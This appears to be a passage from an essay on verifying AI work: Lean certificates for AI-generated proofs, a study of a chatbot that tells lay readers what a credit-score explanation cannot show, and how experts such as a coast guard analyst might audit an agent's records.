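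Once someone has done this work, the certificate settles whether the theorem is true, however badly the paper is written. One of OpenAI's results was the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent much of her career on the conjecture and called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked another AI model what one of the paper's central constructions was supposed to achieve, and it pieced together the answer from claims scattered throughout the text. The proof nevertheless had a Lean certificate. As far as Aaronson could tell, no human had by then understood more than a few of the released proofs.

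The Lean code cannot replace a readable paper. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take more than 200 days. The code is a complete and transparent record of the argument, but it gives a mathematician almost no idea why the theorem is true.

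The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good example of pairing prose with the record. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial (a sum of products) in many yes-or-no variables stays between 0 and 1 and varies by a reasonable amount, at least one variable must noticeably influence its value. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that, if this is true, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about mostly random data with vastly fewer lookups than an ordinary computer. The startup Physical Superintelligence obtained the proof with an unreleased Claude model.

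Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the problem, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he has not yet understood the proof. He believes it because it has a Lean certificate and because other experts have worked through and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford have written a separate exposition, which he recommends to anyone who wants to learn the argument. The certificate establishes the result and the exposition explains the idea, but neither shows how the model found the proof. Aaronson does not know how much the startup's own software contributed compared with the model.

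This gap does little harm to a mathematician, because a theorem is no less true if its discoverer reached it by a strange route. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that an AI proof of a problem he had worked on for years was correct before he had looked at the write-up, and mentioned that there was "supposedly a Lean formalization". If someone has checked the formal statement and compiled the code, accepting the theorem before reading the proof is not deference, because a wrong proof would not have compiled.

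Very little of the ship-watching agent's work can be checked by proof. A program could prove that a reported position lies inside Closed Area 4, given the coordinates of both. It could also prove that the flag follows from the agent's rules, as Consensus does. No proof can establish that a silent transponder means a guilty crew, because that step depends on evidence about ships and people. The analyst, unlike a mathematician, therefore needs to know how the agent weighed the evidence.

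### Telling readers what an explanation does not cover

A reader who opens an attachment may still misjudge what it shows. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a program that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. Each person saw one score explained in three ways: each input's contribution, the smallest changes that would have produced a better score, and curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the rest stayed fixed.

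People correctly read what each explanation showed, but they seldom noticed when the researchers asked about something it did not show. All nine used the curves to rank the inputs by importance, for instance by picking the steepest, although a curve shows how the score would change if an input changed, not how much that input contributed to the current score. Seven assumed the inputs in the list of smallest changes were the most important. Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people settled on the one they liked and used the others to confirm it. A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation did not reliably help either. People received the correct answer but kept their mistaken view of the explanation they had started with.

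The researchers then built a chatbot that deals with the mistake directly. For each question, the Explanation Navigator

1. works out what the user wants to know;
2. compares this with a stored description of the current explanation's purpose, method and limits;
3. if the explanation cannot answer the question, says so and explains why;
4. shows another explanation that can.

In an online study, 316 people used either the full chatbot, a version that stopped after the third step, or no chatbot. They then answered questions about new applicants without help. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation on the screen, so the correct response to those six was "cannot tell from this explanation".

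| | No chatbot | Limits only | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised what the contributions could not show | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Recognised what the curves could not show | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time for the whole study | 10.1 min | 15.7 min | 16.2 min |

People who used the chatbot also got better at the questions that did have an answer, which suggests that its repeated reminders about limits didn't simply teach them to answer "cannot tell" more often. With the contributions, for example, accuracy rose from 67.6% without the chatbot to 80.4% with the full version. People who had used it still missed more than a third of the limits.

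Participants were lay people reading about a single prediction, so the result may not carry over to experts or agents. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which data scientists also misread such explanations, so professional training probably doesn't fully protect readers. The approach should suit the *Corrin Bay* summary, where the analyst risks supplying the missing inference herself. If she asked whether the agent had considered bad weather, the program could reply that the summary does not cover this, then open the part of the log that lists what the agent looked up.

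However, the program would need a reliable description of the summary's limits. For standard methods such as contributions and curves, a researcher can write this description once. But a language model's summary of an agent's work leaves out different things each time, so the program would have to compare each summary with its log. The navigator's statement of limits can keep experts from drawing a false conclusion from the text, but they need the record or a new run of the agent to reach the correct one.

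### Whether experts will open the record

None of these studies shows how often experts look at a record when they don't have to. CORA's physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue. Users of the Explanation Navigator had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants. DiscoveryAgent's reviewers had an hour and only one task, finding errors. An analyst with a patrol boat waiting has less time and a different task, and she may take a link as a sign that someone has checked the claim. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in an answer.

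The burden on experts depends on how much work each check takes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* counts a research agent as auditable only if a reviewer can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using the report, its sources and a structured record of how they connect. In its example, evaluators spent hours tracing one agent's code and logs to find out what the agent had really optimised, which took nearly as much effort as redoing the research. By contrast, CORA's physicians needed an estimated 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or less than two minutes each, including the time to give their own first answer. Highlighted sentences helped keep the reading short.

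Even two minutes per case may be too long. If the coast guard's agent flags 60 ships in a night, reading every record would take two hours. The analyst could save time by giving her own judgement first and opening the record only when she and the agent disagree. CORA's figures give a rough idea of the errors this rule would miss. Physicians and CORA were both right at the start in 473 of 736 cases (64%), so there was no error to find in those. Both were wrong in 44 cases (6%), and the rule would have skipped those where they chose the same wrong answer.

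The astronomer who worked with DiscoveryAgent similarly let the agent run a whole round of experiments without interruption, and looked at the evidence only when choosing what to try next, with the audit agent available. Queen and colleagues report that this reduced "approval fatigue", the weariness of signing off every step. This approach suits a research project that lasts for weeks, but it may be too slow for checking a flagged ship, which may be gone in an hour.

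What the analyst opens matters as much as when she opens it. If the coast guard linked its summaries to textbook pages on how illegal fishers behave, those pages would seem to support almost any flag, much as CORA's passages seemed to support some wrong answers. The line "No reception fault on file" would give her something specific to question. The coast guard could put that line directly under the summary, so she could read it without clicking. It could then include some flags it knew were wrong in an exercise, and compare how often analysts caught them with the line in view and with it behind a link.
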